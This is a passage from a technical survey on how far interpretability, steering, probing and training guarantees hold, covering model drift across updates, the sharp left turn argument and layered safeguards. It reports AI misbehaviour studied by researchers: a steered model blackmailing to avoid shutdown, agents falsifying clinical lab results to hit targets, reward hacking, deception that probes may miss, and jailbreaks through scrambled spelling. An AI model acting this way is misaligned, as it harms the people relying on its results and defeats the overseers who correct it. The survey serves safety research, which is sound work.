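A high ratio of the curvature term to the slope estimate can warn that the linear estimate is unreliable. The ratio is 3.9 in the logistic example. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and most of the flags were false alarms. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

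The ratio doesn't include the third-order error. Zhang and Wang also give a limit for that error, but it depends on how fast the curvature changes along the path. They estimated that rate at three points, and the resulting limit held for 95% of the cases in Gemma-2-2B and 82% in GPT-2, so a developer can't treat it as a proven bound.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign, and that a given component tends to have similar errors across prompts for the same task. Exact tests of a small sample of components can therefore correct the estimates for the rest. On single prompts, this left up to 26% less error than spending the same compute on exact tests of the highest-ranked components. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, it cut the error of the uncorrected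 estimates by 75% to 79%. But if the sample isn't representative, the correction can make the estimates worse.

Accurate estimates for individual components don't guarantee a good account of how they work together. Researchers often select a small set of components, called a circuit, and test whether it reproduces the model's output when they replace everything else. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same method. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score for matching the model behaved worse on new examples.

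### Graphs drawn for one prompt

An attribution graph shows the steps between a prompt and the model's next token. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues drew these graphs by first training a substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that process each token position separately. The substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, consists of features, only a small share of which are active on any given token. Many features correspond to a concept that a person can name.

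On its own, the substitute is a rough copy. Even the largest one for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. For each prompt they study, they therefore make three adjustments:

- They fix the attention weights at their values on that prompt.
- They fix the normalization factors, which rescale the activations at each layer.
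- They add an error node wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, to make up the difference.

Each feature's input is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes, and the adjusted copy reproduces the original's output exactly. This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error nodes would guarantee it even if the transcoder reconstructed nothing. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for the prompt in question, since the error nodes are specific to that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the adjusted copy to a Taylor approximation.

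More useful measures show how much of the graph runs through features. In one example, features accounted for 80% of the input to the most important nodes. A stricter score, which counts only influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node, was 61%. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open replication on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, reports about 95% and 80% on these two measures. People usually read a pruned graph, which explains less. Pruning one graph to 55 nodes left the first score at 70%.

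These scores can fall sharply on the prompts that matter most for safety. When researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace how the model had recognized the request. Transcoders reconstruct activations worst on unusual text, which someone trying to get past a refusal is likely to write.

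A standard graph also leaves out inactive features. In one of the team's case studies, features for "can't answer" were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. To explain why a model invented an answer, a researcher would need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, which a graph of active features doesn't show.

### Do interventions confirm the graphs?

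A graph is a hypothesis until someone tests it on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a successful test. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". They replaced that feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

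Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs by removing features from the original model and measuring the effects on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. When they made the same changes in the adjusted copy and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the sizes of the effects in the copy could become badly wrong.

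They suspect that the fixed normalization factors cause the wrong sizes. Suppose a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, so the first number becomes 0.6. Doubling the first number gives (6, 4), which has a length of 7.2, so the first output rises to 0.83. A copy that still divides by 5 gives 1.2. If the first number grows tenfold, from 3 to 30, the true output is 0.99, while the copy gives 6.

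The case studies are a weaker test than they may appear because the researchers usually changed several features at once, checked only the direction of the effect, and chose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. These results support a claim that a feature matters, but are little evidence of how much it matters.

Fixing the attention weights also hides why the model attends where it does. Given a passage about visiting "Aunt Sally" that ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", but the graph shows only that information came from the earlier "Sally". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains the attention by splitting its score, which is a product of a key and a query, into contributions from pairs of features, such as a feature for an aunt's or uncle's name on each side. Suppressing the feature on the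 key side made the model predict other common names for aunts.

This method also has a drawback. It uses features from a different kind of model, and the links through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may apply only very close to the prompt. When the researchers suppressed a feature in some heads, later heads seemed to compensate, which a graph with fixed attention can't show. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they could get the same effect by altering fewer than half as many heads.

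*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the model's own neurons, so it doesn't need transcoders. On a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons nearly reproduced the model's behaviour when all other neurons were set to their average values. The method has no reconstruction error, but it still fixes attention, normalization and part of each neuron's response at their values on one input. Neurons aren't always the better choice. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that, with 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders had a higher replacement score than neurons, while another did not.

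A feature's label can also mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results, describes two features that both seemed to represent green. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed its answer, but suppressing the other, which turned out to concern numerical colour codes, did not. The researchers then made ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the feature in each group that affected the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.446 using the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw which later features each feature influenced.

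The same problem arose with features for "desperation" in Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, strengthening one of these features led it to blackmail, but strengthening the other candidates had no effect. A developer monitoring one of the others would have been watching the wrong feature.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

Influence functions estimate how a model would have behaved without a particular training example. Let N be the number of examples, ∇L(z) the gradient of the loss on example z, and f a measure of behaviour, such as the log-probability of a response. If training has reached a minimum, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Removing z leaves them slightly out of balance, and the inverse of H, now the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, converts this imbalance into a change in the weights.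 The behaviour therefore changes by about

(1/N)·∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L(z).

A linear estimate of the effect of removing training data can be accurate for a single example and poor for a large share of the data, even when the loss is exactly quadratic. This happens in a model whose only weight is the average of N numbers. When k of the numbers are removed, the estimated change in the average equals the true change multiplied by 1 − k/N. With N = 100, the estimate is 1% too small for removing one number, half the true change for removing 50, and a tenth of it for removing 90.

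Deep networks add another problem, because training usually stops before reaching a minimum and H may have no inverse. In practice, researchers use an approximation of H and add a small positive number, λ, to its diagonal. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae and colleagues, 2022) proves that the result answers a different question, in linearized form. It estimates what happens to the trained weights θ₀ under the objective

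average D(new output, old output) + ε·L(z) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where D measures how far the outputs have moved and ε sets how strongly to fit or unfit z. For the usual loss in language models, D is the KL divergence from the old predictions to the new ones. An influence function therefore describes a small adjustment to the finished model, with penalties for changing its other predictions or its weights. It doesn't predict the result of training again from the start without z.

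*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this interpretation when it applied the method to large models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also describes influence functions as responses to giving a sentence more weight, and uses them to find the sentences that support a model's grammatical preferences. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains that researchers approximate H or compress the gradients to make the calculation practical.

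Some tests do compare the estimates with retrained models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 versions of GPT-2, each fine-tuned on a different half of the data, and checks whether the estimates rank the versions correctly. A correct ranking doesn't show that the estimated changes are the right size. In the averaging example, the estimate for removing half the data is always half the true change, but the estimates still rank all the halves perfectly.

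The evidence from real interventions on language models is mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or removing data. It also describes a data-poisoning method that used influence functions to choose and alter training examples. The method changed behaviour reliably only in vision models, and its effects on language models faded with longer training. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a document may get a high influence score because it and the query share a feature that tends to occur alongside the property of interest, rather than the property itself.

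### How far can a model be steered?

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To compute one, they usually take pairs of texts with and without the behaviour and subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. They then multiply the difference by a number called the strength and add the result to the activations while the model generates text.

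If the effect were linear, doubling the strength would double the effect. The effect can be linear in the log-odds of a behaviour but not in its probability. If each unit of strength adds 1 to the log-odds, a behaviour with a probability of 2% rises to 5% at strength 1, 53% at strength 4 and 98% at strength 8. Extrapolating the probability linearly from a test at strength 1 would greatly underestimate the effect at strength 4.

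The usable range of steering strengths is often narrow. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tested strengths from −2 to 2 because performance worsened outside that range. For each behaviour, it chose the largest strength at which the effect was still increasing. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B towards harmful answers on 313 prompts. At strength 1, all the answers were coherent, but only one was harmful. At strength 3, only 63 answers were coherent, and at strength 5 only 4 were. A low rate of harmful answers can therefore mean that the steering was too weak to have much effect or so strong that the model produced nonsense.

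Steering strengths aren't comparable between layers either. In one 2-billion-parameter model, activations at layer 24 were about 2.5 times as large as at layer 22. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the same settings changed the activations correspondingly more at layer 24 and made the output incoherent.

One explanation is that normal activations occupy a curved region, and pushing them in a straight line moves them out of it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that the later layers become less reliable as activations move away from this region, and curves based on that assumption fit its measurements well. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested the idea with days of the week. Moving activations from Tuesday to Friday along a fitted curve took the model's answers through an orderly sequence, but moving them along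 a straight line did not. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, far from any day.

Even a well-chosen steering strength works better on some inputs than on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about the model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and where the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. Averages can hide this unreliability. If steering raises the log-odds by 3 for half the inputs and lowers them by 1 for the rest,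 the average is still an increase of 1. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which steering moved some concepts in the opposite direction to the one intended.

Steering can also damage unrelated abilities. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) cites earlier work in which high steering strengths sometimes reduced performance about as much as halving pretraining compute.

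### Probes on unfamiliar data

A linear probe reads a property, such as deception, from a model's activations without changing them. It calculates a score w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, and classifies the property as present if the score is positive. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples.

A linear probe's high accuracy on the examples used to fit it may mean very little. *Rift* (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to collect an honest answer and a lie about 12 facts in each of three subjects, geography, science and history. That gives 24 answers per subject, while each activation vector has more than a thousand numbers. With so few examples in so many dimensions, some linear probe can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if their labels are random.

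Performance on subjects the probe wasn't trained on is better evidence, and it was perfect. A probe trained on lies about geography separated every lie about science and history from the honest answers, and the reverse also worked. But all the lies followed a similar template, so the probe may have learned to recognize the template. *Rift* proposes a stricter test, training on one format of deception and testing on another. We can't tell from success across three subjects in a small model whether the probe would detect a lie that a larger model told for its own reasons.

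A probe that is perfect in one format can fail in another. Suppose one activation is x = c + n, where c is 1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer, and n is noise. Another activation, y, equals n and contains no information about lying. The probe x − y cancels the noise and outputs c, so it is always right. Now suppose a new format adds 3 to y. The probe's output becomes c − 3, which is always negative, so it labels every answer honest. If half the answers are lies, its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

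AUC, the usual measure of a probe's performance, would not reveal this failure. It is the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, and it stays at 100% in the example. A developer who uses a fixed threshold needs to know the accuracy at that threshold. If the new format instead makes y independent noise with the same spread as n, AUC falls too, to 63% when each has a standard deviation of 3.

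Fine-tuning can cause the same trouble, because it changes the activations that the probe takes as input. The probe's answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if the activation vector moves less than |w·h + b|/‖w‖, its distance to the probe's boundary. This distance is the answer's certified radius. Fine-tuning can also change the link between a signal and behaviour. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the refusal signal survived harmless fine-tuning, so a probe that measured only that signal might have indicated that the model was still safe.

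A probe can be accurate without identifying what drives the behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared probe directions with steering vectors made from differences between averages. Their cosine similarity was only 0.25 to 0.46, and steering along the probe directions had a weak effect. Similarly, in the example with x and y, the average difference between lies and honest answers is entirely along x, but half of the probe's weight is on y, which has nothing to do with lying.

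### When linear structure extends further

Some linear predictions remain accurate well beyond the data used to make them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measured the effect of one steering vector and used it to predict the effects of related directions from their angles to that vector. Across 14 directions, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 in all six combinations of concept and model. The predicted sizes of the effects were less accurate in some cases, and the comparison kept side effects at a fixed level, so it supports linearity across directions more than linearity at high steering strengths.

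*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a linear measure can also predict where steering will work. The measure applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers and checks how well the result reveals a concept. For 24 families of concepts, it predicted the largest effect of steering, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also predicted steering in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a correlation of 0.85. When a concept was present in the activations but the output layer couldn't decode it, steering had no effect.

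The network's structure gives reason to expect this, because each layer adds its output to a running total, so part of every signal reaches the end without passing through a nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang found that curvature corrections helped little for neurons patched after their own nonlinearity, where the estimates were already close to linear. The slope was also nearly enough on Gemma's number task, where the error was 7%. Linear methods are therefore reasonable for a first search, but their success on one task doesn't justify skipping the exact tests on another, since the same method was off by more than half on factual recall.

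### What a safety claim can assert

A claim based on a linear explanation needs to specify where it is valid. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance if it predicts the interventions' effects within that tolerance and training prepared the model for the altered states they create. The training condition excludes, for example, pushing a feature far beyond any value it normally takes.

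Under this definition, a developer could claim that suppressing a feature stopped a model from giving a harmful answer on 200 stated prompts, and that the explanation predicted the size of the effect to within 20%. The claim applies to those prompts and that version of the weights, so the developer would need to repeat at least some of the tests after fine-tuning.

Claims that something is absent are much harder to support. A model may be deceiving someone even if its graph shows no deceptive step, because the step could be in an error node, an attention pattern or an inactive feature. Similarly, a component with a low attribution score may still matter, and an answer may be dishonest even if a probe detects no deception. To support a claim of absence, a developer needs a limit on what the method misses, such as the one Kramár and colleagues calculate for low-ranked components.

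Exact tests on random prompts can provide another limit on how often an explanation fails. If it passes on all 300 prompts tested, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of prompts from the same source. Reducing that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests with no failures.

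## Can many small safe steps, or one large jump, undo a guarantee?

A guarantee about one version of a model may no longer hold ten versions later, even if every update in between was small. It may also fail all at once if a single large gain in ability takes the model beyond what its developer tested.

### How small steps add up

Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not. After several updates, the total variation from the first policy is therefore at most the sum of the total variations of the separate steps. *MMLA* (2026) combines this with Pinsker's inequality. If update i has a KL divergence of κᵢ from the policy just before it, then after K updates

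TV(π_K, π₀) ≤ √(κ₁/2) + … + √(κ_K/2).

At 0.01 nats per update, each term is about 0.07, so the bound exceeds 1 at the 15th update and no longer rules anything out. It also holds only for a fixed prompt and history.

For small steps, the square root of the KL divergence behaves like a length, measured by the Fisher information matrix. One hundred steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction go 100 times as far as one step, which makes the KL 10,000 times as large, or about 100 nats. If the steps are at right angles to each other, their squared lengths add and the total is about 1 nat. Random directions in a space of billions of weights are almost at right angles, so noise accumulates slowly. Training against one reward model repeatedly pushes in similar directions, so the total can come much closer to 100 nats.

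Divergence can grow even faster than this rule suggests when a rare response becomes common. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million, and each update raises it as much as a divergence limit of 0.01 nats allows. Its probability is 0.16% after one update, 1% after two, 13% after six and 50% after twelve. The twelve divergences sum to 0.12 nats, and the length rule predicts 1.4, but the last policy is 6.2 nats from the first. A trust region that limits each update relative to the latest policy therefore doesn't limit the total change over training.

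### Moving the reference during training

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy does restrain the whole journey. Some developers give up that restraint by periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy. If training found the exact optimum each time, every reset would multiply the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the penalty weight. After t rounds, the policy would be

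π_t(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(t·r(y)/β),

as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, derive. This is the optimum for a single penalty of β/t towards the first model. Twenty rounds at β = 1 therefore allow as much as one round at β = 0.05.

Huang and colleagues present this as an advantage. If the reference stays fixed, the penalty must be weak for the model to improve much. They construct a case where, under such a weak penalty, the average reward rises while the best response becomes exponentially rare, and training then stalls. With resets, each round can have a strong penalty and the model can still reach the optimum. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the starting model needs 1,000 attempts on average to produce a best response. After 100 rounds at β = 1, the average reward is within 0.08 of the maximum, provided each round ends within 3 × 10⁻¹⁰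 nats of its target. On at least 79% of prompts, the probability of a best response also never falls below half its starting value.

So local steps can add up to a global guarantee if each leads towards the same goal, which here is maximizing the training reward. If that reward is a faulty proxy, the theorem guarantees that training reaches the proxy's optimum.

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used resets for prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL, in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model through eight successive runs, on tasks where a program could check the answers. They found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates, so they reset both the reference model and the optimizer's internal state when scores fell or stopped improving. One reset followed a sharp drop in coding scores, which then recovered. By the end,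 average scores had risen by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. The penalty weight was 0.0001, so even without resets, a one-point gain in reward would have offset the penalty on up to 10,000 nats of divergence from the reference. Their benchmarks covered reasoning, coding and following instructions, so they don't show whether refusals survived.

Resets can also reduce over-optimization. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and treated a larger reward model as the true reward. The table shows how often that larger model scored the trained models' summaries above reference summaries.

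| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A fixed reference with a smaller β has the same optimum in theory, but no value of β they tried on the smaller Pythia model matched the resets. The resulting policy therefore depends on the path training takes as well as on the formula for the optimum. They suggest that training for long enough between resets leads to flatter regions, where small changes in the weights hardly alter the reward and the reward model is more accurate. Resets showed no advantage on a second task, following general instructions, where a 3-billion-parameter model trained with resets won 49.2% of comparisons, against 52.8% when trained with an ordinary KL penalty.

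Developers disagree about which reference to use. *KLong* (2026) trains agents for very long tasks using the policy from the previous iteration, while *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) keeps the base model as the reference throughout. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes runs where the reward rises steadily while scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends a stronger penalty or an earlier stop, rather than a refreshed reference, if the reference is meant to preserve the base model's abilities. Refreshing the reference resets the measured KL to zero, but the model is still as far from the base model as before.

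### Collecting new evidence along the way

A reset moves the reference point without checking anything there, whereas iterated RLHF includes a check in every round. People compare responses from the latest policy, and the developer trains a new reward model on those comparisons before continuing. The new reward model is then accurate near the current policy.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter language model, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive at similar distances for every method of combining data that they tested from a fresh start. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, although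 some over-optimization remained and the gains shrank after the third round.

The starting policy also mattered, and restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable. When each round continued from the last policy, KL divergence from the original compounded, and the policy over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's starting and final policies gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. A better reward model therefore doesn't necessarily repair a damaged policy, and going back to an earlier version may be safer than continuing to train a bad one.

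### Successive product updates

Companies also replace whole models, often with new training data and methods, so a new version may not be a small step from the old one. Several groups have run the same safety tests on successive versions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 simulated workplaces where an agent can meet a target only by breaking a rule. In one, a clinical trial needs 50 eligible patients a day but only 30 qualify, and an agent overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others. Each scenario had two variants, one where the agent was told to produce the result and one where it was only rewarded for doing so. A panel of four language models judged the agents' actions.

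Across nine pairs of older and newer models, the rate of serious violations fell in five and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases. The rate rose from 6.3% in GPT-5.1 to 21.2% in GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% in Grok 4.1 to 62.8% in Grok 4.20. Violations became less severe in three other families.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of four model families and had people rate the answers. Harmful answers were more common in the newer GPT and Claude models, which also refused outright less often, and less common in the newer Pixtral model. The size of the changes is unclear. For GPT, the separate rates for prompts with and without images imply a rise of about 21 percentage points, but the paper's summary gives 8. For Qwen, one set of figures shows a rise and the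 other a fall. The two rounds also used different numbers of raters.

Comparing only a model's first and last versions can miss a less safe version between them. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that automated attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4, though it used only three runs per model. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for code in three Chinese model families, where the gap between working code and secure code widened in the middle versions before narrowing in the newest.

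These results don't look like steady drift in one direction. They suggest that each new version needs its own tests, because a predecessor's good record is weak evidence about its successor.

### One large jump

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI argued that the most serious failure would come suddenly. He predicted that some AI system would at some point start to generalize far outside its training, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that the good behaviour training produced would not carry over with its abilities. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

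The argument starts from the claim that many different training tasks teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately and getting things done, so progress on any of them leads towards the same skills. Nothing comparable moves a system towards the goals its developers intended, because those skills serve almost any goal equally well. The skills may even work against the trained restraints. For example, a system that has learned to accept shutdown in simple games may later understand that shutdown would prevent it from achieving anything else.

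Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and enjoying food and sex helped them do so. When people became intelligent enough to understand this, they kept pursuing those pleasures and invented contraception, rather than adopting the goal of having as many descendants as possible.

One historical case is weak evidence for a prediction about engineered systems, and Soares grants that people, unlike natural selection, can foresee problems and adjust their training. The argument also doesn't provide a usable local guarantee. Its reference point is a level of capability, but nobody has a measure of distance from that level that would show where good behaviour stops carrying over, so a developer can't calculate a valid region or show that a planned model lies inside it.

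Soares listed in advance some observations that should not reassure anyone, such as models answering moral questions well. He might change his mind if models passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn. A technical understanding of intelligence might also change it. He concedes that people who doubt the argument may keep doubting it until it is too late.

### Gradual progress and self-correction

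A commenter on Steven Byrnes's review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, argues that progress may be gradual enough for developers to check each generation and fix what they find, though AI systems improving themselves without human involvement could break this pattern. A reply in the same thread objected that the absence of a sharp turn so far is poor evidence that none will come. Byrnes also sets out the opposite thesis, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision the AI will have, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

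Gradual progress helps only if problems appear in tests before they become dangerous, and if someone acts on them. The regressions that Li and colleagues found suggest that the first condition can be met, since 40 scenarios were enough to reveal them. But outside researchers found them in models already available to customers.

Other results from the same benchmark fit Soares's warning about moral questions. When the researchers asked models to judge records of their own behaviour, GPT-5.5 recognized 14 of its 17 serious violations as unethical and Grok 4.20 recognized 46 of 49, so being able to recognize the violations had not prevented them. Good conduct on one task also failed to carry over to similar tasks. Agents committed serious violations in 66.7% of runs when preparing results for a journal and in 4.5% when preparing them for a grant application, although the available actions were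 almost the same. However, Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs, so greater capability doesn't always bring worse behaviour. None of these models made the kind of jump Soares describes, so the central prediction remains untested.

Paul Christiano proposed a different reason for hope, based on corrigible systems, which accept correction and help people carry it out. Even if such a system understood its overseers' preferences only roughly, it would still predict that they want its successors to understand them better, so it would help build better successors. A neighbourhood of imperfect systems would then lead to the same good outcome. Christiano calls this neighbourhood a basin of attraction.

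Suppose each generation inherits a fraction k of its predecessor's error and adds a new error of 0.1. If k is 0.5, the total never exceeds 0.2. If k is 1, the total grows by 0.1 each generation and reaches 1 after ten, and if k is 1.2, it reaches 2.6 after ten. Christiano's claim amounts to saying that k is below 1 for systems that are corrigible enough.

Nobody has measured anything like k. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which people find faults, understand them and fix them. If that is right, k depends on the engineers' skill as well as the system's willingness to be corrected, and any fault that tests miss carries over in full. Max Harms, who wants developers to train for corrigibility as the only goal, told Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical work has tested that approach.

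### Do several safeguards cover more than one?

If any one of several safeguards is enough to prevent harm, together they protect wherever at least one of them works. This combined region may be hardly larger than the region a single safeguard covers if the safeguards depend on similar data or assumptions.

Suppose a model's trained refusals miss 10% of harmful requests, and so does a separate filter. If their failures are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both, but if they always fail together, 10% do and the filter adds nothing. A partly shared weakness gives a result in between. For example, suppose 5% of harmful requests use an unusual format that always defeats both safeguards, and each safeguard independently misses 5.3% of the rest. Each still misses about 10% overall, but 5.3% of harmful requests get past both, and adding more safeguards with the same weakness could never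 bring that below 5%. A test on ordinary requests alone would find a joint failure rate of only 0.28%, even though someone who discovered the unusual format could get through every time.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) looked for shared weaknesses among seven alignment techniques. They listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as sudden jumps in capability, early deception by the model, collusion between AI systems, and dangerous generalization from safety training. They used theoretical arguments to judge which techniques each condition threatens.

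Three techniques that fit easily into current training had nearly the same weaknesses. RLHF was vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. The other two, feedback from AI systems and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one, were vulnerable to the same five and to collusion. Six of the seven techniques were vulnerable to dangerous generalization. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without acting. It would probably be less capable than ordinary models, so developers would have reason not to use it.

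The most promising practical pair was AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations. Dangerous generalization was the only condition that clearly threatened both. Dung and Mai caution that it is still unclear whether debate works in practice or combines well with current training.

Their analysis is exploratory and measures no failure rates, so it can suggest which techniques to combine but not how much safer the combination would be. Some entries in their table are also uncertain. For example, they list iterated amplification, in which people break up tasks for AI systems and train new systems on the results, as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

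### When should a developer test again?

Developers' safety frameworks set conditions for repeating an evaluation. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed this way. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also covered significant changes in how people could use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it.

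If each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth release after a full assessment passes the fourfold threshold when compared with the assessed model. No release would pass it if each were compared only with the previous one. The six-month rule also catches small changes that add up.

A trigger based on capability can still miss a change in behaviour, since a model can become less safe without becoming much more capable. Li and colleagues therefore recommend running safety tests on every new version, as programmers rerun old tests after changing their code. Testers also need to search for new attacks on each version, because in the Gemma study, attacks that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time.

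By the triangle inequality, the total effect of many small updates is at most the sum of their individual effects. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of a set of prompts, the developer will accept 1%, and each update changes the distribution of responses to those prompts by a total variation of at most 0.001. The failure rate is then guaranteed to stay within the limit for nine updates. By Pinsker's inequality, an update meets that bound if its KL divergence is at most 0.000002 nats per response. For an update of 0.01 nats, the same inequality allows a total variation several times larger than the entire allowance of 0.009, so the developer would need to test again immediately.

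## How can one tell during training that optimization has outrun its guarantee?

Numerical optimization has a standard check for this. Before each step, the program uses a local model of the function, such as a straight line, to predict the step's gain. After the step, it divides the actual gain by the predicted one. *A simple and practical adaptive trust-region method* (2024) describes how classical methods enlarge the trust region when this ratio is close to 1 and shrink it when the ratio is close to 0.

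The function x − 5x² has slope 1 at zero. For a step of length r from zero, the linear approximation predicts a gain of r and the actual gain is r − 5r², so the ratio of actual to predicted gain is 1 − 5r. At a step of 0.4 the ratio is −1, so the program rejects the step and halves it. At 0.2 the ratio is 0, so the program halves the step again. At 0.1 the ratio is 0.5, which a typical threshold would accept. The program finds a workable step without using a bound on the curvature.

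*A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) applies the same ratio to reinforcement learning, using the surrogate objective to predict the gain. The main obstacle is noise in the measured gain. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, about equally often, and the surrogate predicts a gain of one percentage point. With 1,000 responses from each policy, the standard error of the measured gain is 2.2 points, so the ratio could easily come out at 3 or −1 even if the step achieves the predicted gain. Cutting the standard error to a quarter of the predicted gain would take 80,000 responses from each policy.

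*Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) rejects the ratio test because a noisy measurement can hide a real improvement, and the radius would then shrink towards zero even though the predictions were good. The paper sets the radius from the size of the optimizer's own steps, which avoids the noise but no longer compares predictions with actual results.

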